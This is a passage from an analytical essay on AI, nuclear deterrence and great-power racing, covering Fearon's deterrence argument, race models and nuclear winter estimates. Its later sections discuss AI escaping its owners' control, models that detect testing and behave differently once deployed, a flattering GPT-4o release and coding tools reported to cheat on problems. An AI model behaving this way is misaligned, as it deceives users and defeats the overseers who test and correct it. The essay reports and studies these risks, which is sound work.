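Kenneth Waltz drew the most optimistic conclusion from this. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, Waltz (1981) expected new countries to acquire nuclear weapons only occasionally, and argued that the weapons make war less likely by making it more destructive for those who fight it. In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) also rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, describes his world as one of safety nets beneath safety nets. In that world, owning the bomb makes any state cautious, and weak states most of all. If two nuclear states fought anyway, a few well-chosen warheads would probably frighten both into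 stopping.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues against Waltz in their book-length debate, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan expects more nuclear states to lead to more accidents, miscalculation and trouble from the habits of military organisations. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time.

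In the survival model, a tenth nuclear state would make the world safer, as Waltz's argument requires, only if its bomb made the ten states, on average, at least a tenth less dangerous than the nine were before. The bomb might do this if it kept an especially dangerous quarrel from escalating, but caution by the new nuclear state would not be enough. The reply to the pessimists about AI requires only that existing deterrents keep working.

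### An auction instead of a wrestling match

The fullest argument that nuclear weapons will still deter conquest as AI advances is the political scientist James Fearon's "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Fearon thinks no AI, from the models of 2025 to superintelligence, will do much to help one state take large amounts of territory from another that has nuclear weapons.

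North Korea is his example. Its economy is minuscule, and its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of that of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today North Korea can deter an invasion without an ally. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has failed to stop the Kim government from developing its own.

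Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear rival. Wealth used to decide wars because it paid for bigger armies, but a bigger army is little use against an opponent who can still destroy your cities even after losing. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a 2026 interview with two researchers, gives the example of the United States, which is 15 times richer than Russia but still cannot dictate to it.

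North Korea is an imperfect test because its bomb is probably not the only thing that protects it. Fearon notes that Seoul is close enough to the border for conventional missiles to devastate it, and nobody invaded the North in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. Still, the case shows how little a vast advantage in wealth and weapons has achieved against a small nuclear state.

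Fearon compares the change to a move from wrestling matches to auctions. In a wrestling match, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. In a nuclear crisis, the two sides bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side losing on the battlefield can always raise its bid. Suppose each government would lose 100 units in a nuclear war, while by backing down one would lose 10 and the other 2. On the simplest assumptions, the first will accept up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war rather than back down, and the second only up to 2 per cent, so the first should prevail even if its conventional forces are weaker.

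The auction makes conquest unlikely, but Fearon acknowledges that it still leaves a risk of nuclear war. If both governments would lose 10 by backing down, each might accept a risk of up to 10 per cent in a single crisis, a hundred times the yearly figure of 0.1 per cent used for illustration above. He expects nuclear war to become more likely the more both sides care about the prize, and lists Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as places that rivals have cared about.

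### Thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse

AI could end this situation if it let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

To carry out a disarming first strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at once, along with missiles on trucks, bombers that might be hidden or airborne, and buried stores of spare weapons. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each essential and 99.9 per cent reliable, it would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. If each step were 99.99 per cent reliable, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, still leaving a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. Real plans have backups, so these figures understate the attacker's chances.

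However, nobody could find out the true figures. Planners of a disarming strike have only simulations built on their own assumptions, because the strike happens once and the enemy never takes part in rehearsals. Engineers, by contrast, can improve a national air traffic system by watching it run every day. AI might produce better simulations, but Fearon points out that it would be very hard to tell whether its forecasts were better or badly misleading. He claims only that no leader could be confident of success, which is much easier to defend than the claim that a strike would fail.

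The defender can also make itself unpredictable. If a general chooses between several plans by tossing a coin in private, no machine can work out the choice before the order goes out, because it can't get the information it would need. Other events depend on too many small causes for anyone to forecast. Fearon suggests asking whether AI could predict next week's winning lottery number, or whether it will be raining in Beijing on a given day months from now.

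If new sensors made the oceans transparent, the great powers could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the enemy's submarine hunters. They could protect their nuclear systems from hacking by isolating them more strictly from outside networks and keeping randomised code tables on paper. Even after a successful cyberattack on communications, the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side repaired the damage.

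### Why more sensors may not find every submarine

Part of Fearon's case rests on the work of Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Many analysts fear that AI will combine satellite images, radar, sonar and intercepted signals into a complete picture of where a rival's weapons are. Herbert Lin (2025), in a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains why Geist does not expect this. American commanders have long predicted something like it. In 1996 the Air Force chief of staff said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface.

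Geist's first reason is that data can be wrong. A sensor may be faulty, or the enemy may have planted a false report of troop movements. To combine doubtful data, a computer needs some theory of which items to ignore, and that theory has to come from outside the data. Any extra information that might help choose the theory could be wrong too.

His second reason comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Fifty objects, each of which could be either a missile launcher or a decoy, allow about a thousand trillion combinations, and every further object doubles the number. New data rules out some combinations but also has to be checked against everything else. Geist argues that this work can grow faster than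 any computer can keep up with, and an answer is useless if the launchers have moved by the time it arrives.

Lin admires the book but notes that the complexity result applies to the worst case, which commanders may never face, and that computers can often approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, denies that complexity theory sets any practical bounds on AI, because the theory's results mostly concern fully general methods applied to ever larger problems.

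These are good objections to treating Geist's argument as a proof. But approximate answers are less useful for this task than for most, because an attacker who finds nine submarines out of ten leaves one that can destroy the attacker's cities. Approximate answers would help mainly if missile defences could stop the missiles launched by whatever survived.

Geist also makes an argument about countermeasures that doesn't depend on complexity. A submarine's owner knows its weaknesses better than the enemy does and can test ways of hiding it, while the enemy has to guess how the owner has responded. Lin recalls that when radar made bombers visible, air forces began jamming it and flying low. AI may help the side that hides at least as much as the side that seeks. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes two hypothetical tools, underwater drones that imitate the behaviour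 of missile submarines and software that splices false images into an enemy's satellite feed. In another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Çise Karadeniz (2025) counts Geist's "fog-of-war machines" among the book's most inventive ideas.

A world full of such deception might not be stable. Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. An earlier RAND report that he co-wrote similarly warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might substantially undermine a state's sense of security, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

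### Missile defence and other ways to deliver a bomb

Fearon thinks a perfect defence against nuclear attack would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way round the earth in orbit can change course unpredictably. Cheap decoys make defence much harder still. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own.

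A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and Fearon asks why a state that feared a missile shield could not smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance. He notes that Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields.

Someone can always reply that AI would detect the smuggling too. Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, nobody can plan against it. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers in charge of nuclear weapons, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among a country's five biggest problems by then.

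Fearon's remedies carry risks that the argument about conquest leaves out. A nuclear device hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident, or a gang could find it. Missiles that need no contact after launch are safe from hackers, but nobody can call them back, and he compares them to *Dr. Strangelove*. He accepts that the race to restore a threatened deterrent could be dangerous. So second-strike forces might survive every advance in AI even as the yearly risk of a nuclear explosion rose.

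### Could a rich enough attacker do it anyway?

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that disarming strikes have been too expensive, not physically impossible. He compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, but only for the country that leads in AI.

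That country could then afford fleets of radar satellites to spot the wakes of submarines, laser satellites that can see up to 200 metres underwater in clear weather, underwater drones to follow the submarines detected, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, which would weaken one of the moral restraints on ordering it.

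The price cuts are the weakest part of his argument. In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but the tenfold cut he forecasts would only bring it level with the missile. He supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket-launch companies, which spend between about half and 70 per cent of their budgets on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from manufacturing, some of which is also desk work, and from cheaper components. This is possible, but his figures don't establish it.

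Pimpale also doesn't explain how the attacker would rehearse the strike or deal with bombs already hidden in its own cities. A weaker defender could also use decoys and camouflage, which are cheap. Partly for this reason, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, considers it unlikely that a first strike alone could undo deterrence.

His scenario is more plausible against some countries than others. North Korea best illustrates Fearon's argument, but it has far fewer warheads than Russia and much less room to hide them, so its deterrent may be the first that AI threatens. Timing also matters, because countermeasures take time to build and Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the other side did not adapt.

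Predictions that mutual deterrence is about to end predate the current worry about AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars made one in 2006 and repeated it 17 years later. No state has attempted a disarming strike since 2006. Fearon would expect this, but it does not show that such a strike would have failed.

### What follows for racing and preventive attack

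Much of the case for racing assumes that the winner could dominate everyone else. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent AI could locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, if he is right, the first country with this capability would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute from the others or annex much of the world. The commentary expresses uncertainty about whether he is right.

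If Fearon is right, the leader in AI could do none of this to Russia or China. A great power that fell behind would have reason to worry about its economy, but not about conquest, so it would have much less reason to cut corners to catch up. It would also have much less reason to attack its rival's laboratories, and an attack would be dangerous because the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani also say that the risks and stakes of competition over AI will depend heavily on whether deterrence holds.

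Fearon has a second argument against racing, which applies even if he is wrong about the limits of AI. If AI could do anything that physics permits, he argues, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust their own government with it. He thinks the only rational policy would then be to stop all work on such AI everywhere, by force if necessary, rather than try to finish first.

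Some military reasons to compete would remain. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI could give a similar advantage in a war against a country without nuclear weapons, or over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Fearon mentions that China might use AI to disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire, but a government that cares about Taiwan is unlikely to stop competing because of a guess.

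Leaders would also have to believe Fearon's argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and colleagues, warns that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon agrees that a nuclear war is more likely to start from mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned attack.

### What a threat of retaliation cannot reach

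Fearon takes his list of five dangers from earlier RAND work: sudden wonder weapons, a shift in the balance of power, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, AI systems that act on their own, and general instability. His argument addresses the first two. He thinks non-experts with weapons of mass destruction are a more serious problem, and expects AI to make it worse. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he considers it obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He is slightly less worried about states, because they fear retaliation and would struggle to protect their own populations from a pathogen they had released.

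On small groups, then, the best-known defender of nuclear deterrence against AI largely agrees with Bostrom.

Fearon writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. He also doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues read this as a reason to discount the threat, and reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

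The reply is correct about probability but a little unfair to Fearon, who was asking what a government can usefully plan for and did not say that the threat was unlikely. If humans cannot judge what superintelligence could do, as the gorilla comparison suggests, they also cannot be confident that it would defeat every countermeasure. However, the reply does show that Fearon's conclusion covers only AI that stays under a state's control.

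Cold War experience offers little help with AI that does not obey its owners. According to the Modern War Institute essay, even the nuclear doomsday device feared during the Cold War was a rudimentary object, whereas advanced AI might have a will of its own. Governments keep nuclear weapons safe mainly by controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. A bomb does not choose its target, so it was enough to deter the few people who could order its use. An AI system that acted against its owners' wishes would have no capital city to threaten, and it might provoke retaliation against a government that had never decided to attack.

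## The view that rivalry is dangerous because it speeds up AI at the cost of safety

A third group of writers worries mainly about AI that acts against its owners. They think great-power rivalry could end in catastrophe even if no government attacked another, because governments hurrying to build advanced AI first would not take the time to make it safe.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard two of their three risks as familiar, since states in earlier arms races could also fall behind or provoke a war. They regard the third, loss of control, as new. Warships have no aims of their own, so the winner of a naval race still controlled its larger navy. A country that won a race to superintelligence might lose control of the system and be defeated as completely as its rival. A decisive lead could let a state rule the world, which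 no state has ever done, but a system that escaped the state's control could rule instead.

The underlying difficulty is alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers can train a system to behave well without learning why it does so, and it may behave differently once in use. Recent models can often detect when someone is testing them. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The argument about racing assumes only that safety takes time and that rivalry leaves less of it, so it does not depend on a precise estimate of the risk.

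### Why speed costs safety

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain the connection with a picture borrowed from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) A developer is safe as long as its systems stay within the range of capability that it knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, capability research moves the systems towards its edge, and testing estimates how far away the edge is. Someone must also be able to stop development when the edge is close. Much safety research consists of tests that reveal dangers, and these are of little use to a company that will release the system anyway. Racing therefore diverts money from safety research and also makes the existing research less useful.

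Supporters of speed reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing down would hold back their work too. But researchers also need time with each model. If racing doubles the pace of development, they have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable one arrives. Some precautions are also hard to speed up, even with a lot of help from AI, such as passing a law or negotiating an agreement between two governments that would keep the loser of a race from starting a war.

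### A race in which caution loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

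A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *seε*/*μ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and on those occasions it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. It keeps cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

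*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With *μ* = 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much as the difference between the most and least capable teams possible. Two fully hostile teams then choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five fully hostile teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If the teams are half-hostile (*e* = 0.5), two teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero, but with five teams it is 60 per cent.

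The number of teams matters because each team in a large field is unlikely to win, and so is unlikely to face the consequences of its own recklessness. The risk also falls as skill becomes more important relative to shortcuts, which the model represents with a higher *μ*. When *μ* is 2, even two fully hostile teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them.

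The percentages depend on untested assumptions, such as a fixed rate of exchange between safety and speed. The direction of each effect is more useful, but the model still leaves out rivals who would prefer a disaster to defeat, because it caps enmity at 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might think this way, as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" suggested. High enmity is not always a mistake, since someone who expects a rival's victory to bring permanent worldwide tyranny has good reason to put *e* close to 1.

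### What rivals know about each other

In this model, disaster is least likely when teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capabilities, including their own. If two fully hostile teams learn everyone's capabilities first, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. With five such teams, it rises from 80 to 83 per cent. The increase is much larger for two half-hostile teams, from zero to about 42 per cent.

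The strongest team can be only as cautious as its lead allows, because if it were more cautious, the runner-up could take fewer precautions and overtake it. Two teams are on average a third of the capability range apart, so when they are fully hostile the leader's average safety level is one third. In a field of five, the leader is on average only a sixth of the range ahead. Teams with no information about capabilities cannot tell when the race is close.

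This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so the weaker of two states sometimes wins. They compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. Public knowledge is more dangerous only if a small lead almost decides who wins. In other races it reduces the danger overall, because states that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less.

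The atomic bomb is an example of the harm that can come from not knowing a rival's progress. American officials didn't know how far Germany's bomb project had got, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter most when a technology improves on an existing one. AI development today arguably fits that description, since more computing power fairly reliably produces a better model, so the finding is less reassuring about AI than it first appears.

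### When safety research backfires

Making a technology safer can tempt governments to use more dangerous versions of it. Suppose a government can deploy a weak system with a 2 per cent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 per cent chance. It deploys the weak one because it thinks 20 per cent is too much. Researchers then halve the danger of the powerful system to 10 per cent. The government accepts this risk and switches, raising the chance of disaster from 2 to 10 per cent.

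Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study this effect, known as risk compensation, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model of two competing states, risk compensation can cancel or reverse the benefit of safety research as long as the states are holding back from the riskiest versions of a technology. In the example above, any further safety improvement lowers the risk once the government has switched.

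Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share their safety research even with rivals, since no state gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also argue that sharing could reverse the unilateralist's curse, because a single state that solved the alignment problem could give the solution to everyone. Risk compensation is a reason for some care about what to share, since a safety technique could make a rival willing to build something it had avoided. Sharing a lock for weapons that the rival has already deployed is safer.

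### How much time a race might cost

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how competition affects the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three labs racing, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule fixed the share of computing power that each lab could use to make its models more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent. Labs race partly because arriving first wins customers, and partly because each bears only some of the danger its speed creates. If just one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the world gets much less than the full benefit.

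Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose the assumed speed. The model therefore shows what would follow if labs raced this fast, not that they will. The large benefit of delay also depends on how much safety researchers learn. Gan assumes that a year of their work removes about 64 per cent of the danger still to come. If they learned nothing that made later systems safer, delay could increase the risk by keeping dangerous systems in use for longer.

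Rivals may also slow down without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed regardless is no longer a stable outcome, and each firm is willing to wait as long as the other does. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

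But selfish firms would tolerate a great deal of risk before slowing down. Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race, and that safety research advances half as fast as the firms could. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with a constant risk, moving together at the pace of safety research is more profitable than racing only if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10 per cent a year. They note that firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down sooner. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

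Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that can hide its progress has time to build a large lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they cannot respond to each other and gain nothing from watching each other. AI companies are more like firms that interact every day and can reward rivals that show restraint and punish those that don't.

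### What people and companies do

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people compete in a simplified AI race. In each round a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but a maximum of 90 per cent made them no more careful than one of 60 per cent. A player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

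When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found modest evidence that people were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind had the same effect is weaker, despite the paper's title. That effect was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people treat a risk they impose on everybody, because an unsafe move endangered only the player who made it.

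The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that AI companies already cut corners. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he notes that by 2025 leading companies gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better testing methods might explain some of this change, but he thinks that in that case companies would have fixed more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools cheated on coding problems. These examples show haste, and competition is a plausible explanation, as Brundage argues, but a company without competitors might also have hurried to earn money.

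Brundage also points out that, as of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reserved the right in their safety policies to relax their safeguards if competitors did. He treats this as an admission that high standards are hard to maintain under competition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, a conditional promise can help sustain restraint, because each firm knows that if it races ahead, the other will too. The same clause could discourage any company from being the first to lower its standards but, if one did so anyway, allow the others to follow.

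In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

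On 29 September, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects the audits to lower the risk somewhat but not to slow anyone down, because the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Even a company that sincerely wants a limit for everyone has a reason to race until one exists.

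### The case for racing anyway

Supporters of racing often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs like these and revise them.

| Outcome | Payoffs in the case for racing | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 each | 3 each |
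| One side races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both sides race | 2 each | 1 each |

They reduce the payoff when both sides race because hasty development is dangerous. They reduce the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A rival only slightly behind might still defend itself, or steal or sabotage the leading model. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the other side does.

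This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because with the revised payoffs racing is still never worse than holding back, whatever the rival does, and it is better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need their further claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If racing were certain to provoke the rival into racing too, holding back would be the better choice as long as the chance of the rival racing anyway was less than two in three. That figure is illustrative, since they intend the payoffs only as a ranking. They also mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case the payoffs understate the danger of racing.

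Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for an American lead. He fears that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could impose lasting totalitarian rule. He also thinks a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it for extra alignment work. The models partly support him. In the version where every team's capability is public, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states far apart compete less. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a very hostile state that is not too far behind will cut corners to catch up.

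A lead might also not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at the second or third of five levels of security, and that only the fifth would stop a powerful state determined to steal a model. Rendall and colleagues add that China might attack before the United States had finished building superintelligence, and that an American monopoly on it could serve an American dictator. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, since in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner's fear of tyranny is reasonable, but his plan works only if the lead is large, secure and held by people willing to give up some of it for safety.

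Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer because it would shorten the dangerous period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals' systems can do. She thinks such uncertainty causes more crises than power does. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI might later help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

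Kreps's argument mainly concerns wars that start from misjudgement, and ending ambiguity sooner would not make an AI system easier to control. Her argument also requires that governments can follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use, but a race gives them reasons to hide both. In 2025 she assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period for racing to shorten. Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his forecast is more accurate, racing would save little time.

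### Whether there is a race

The governments of the United States and China may not be racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that in a real race, governments would spend heavily on the most advanced AI, researchers would no longer move freely between countries, and companies would no longer publish their models for anyone to use. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They also pointed out that the United States had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

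Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and an interest in policies that favour them. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that some regulations, such as those on copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances against China.

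An interested party can still be right, and Rendall and colleagues accept that some of these people believe what they say. They also limit their claims about China to its public behaviour. Governments can hide such efforts, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons, so the lack of visible evidence is only moderately reassuring. The United States is open about its intention to race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

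Companies would compete even if the two governments did not. American labs would have commercial reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry, and neither Gan's model nor Fudenberg and Koh's depends on there being a second country. Great-power rivalry matters here mostly because it makes the companies harder to slow down. A government could impose a common speed limit on the firms under its control, but opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, argue that this would give foreign competitors the lead. This argument can be effective even if China is not racing, and if Washington acts on it by speeding up, Beijing may decide that it has to race.

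## How much damage a nuclear war could do

The argument from the Cold War depends on how much damage nuclear arsenals could do, as well as on how leaders behaved. If the arsenals could not have ended civilisation, or could not have killed everyone, the Cold War was an easier test than advanced AI may be.

A nuclear war could cause mass death, civilisational devastation or extinction. Bostrom sets the threshold for civilisational devastation at the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

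Everyone in the dispute agrees that a nuclear war could cause mass death. In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers led from Rutgers University published estimates for wars of several sizes. In the smallest, India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over each other's cities and kill 27 million people directly. In the largest, 4,400 much more powerful weapons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and kill 360 million.

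That death toll is several times that of the Second World War, but it is only about 5 per cent of the population in the team's data, little more than a third of Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold. The seven target countries produce more than half of world output, so the war might still meet his economic test if their economies stayed in ruins for a decade. The war could kill 15 per cent of humanity only if most of the victims died of something other than the explosions.

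### From burning cities to failed harvests

The most likely cause of those further deaths is famine caused by nuclear winter, a long global cooling that results from smoke. The heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose powerful column of hot air carries soot upwards.

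The effects on climate depend heavily on how high the soot rises. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which lifts them higher, and less light reaches the ground. The land cools quickly, rainfall patterns shift, and crops ripen late or not at all.

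Scientists have observed part of this process in smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020. The sun warmed the smoke, which rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, about 1/250 of the amount in the smallest nuclear war that the Rutgers team modelled.

In the team's models, 5 million tonnes of soot cools cropland by up to 1.5°C, and the main crops yield 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years. Even this would be the biggest shortfall since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, cropland cools by almost 15°C, and the crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories three or four years after the war.

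| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotonnes | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotonnes | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotonnes | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotonnes | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
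| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotonnes | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotonnes | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

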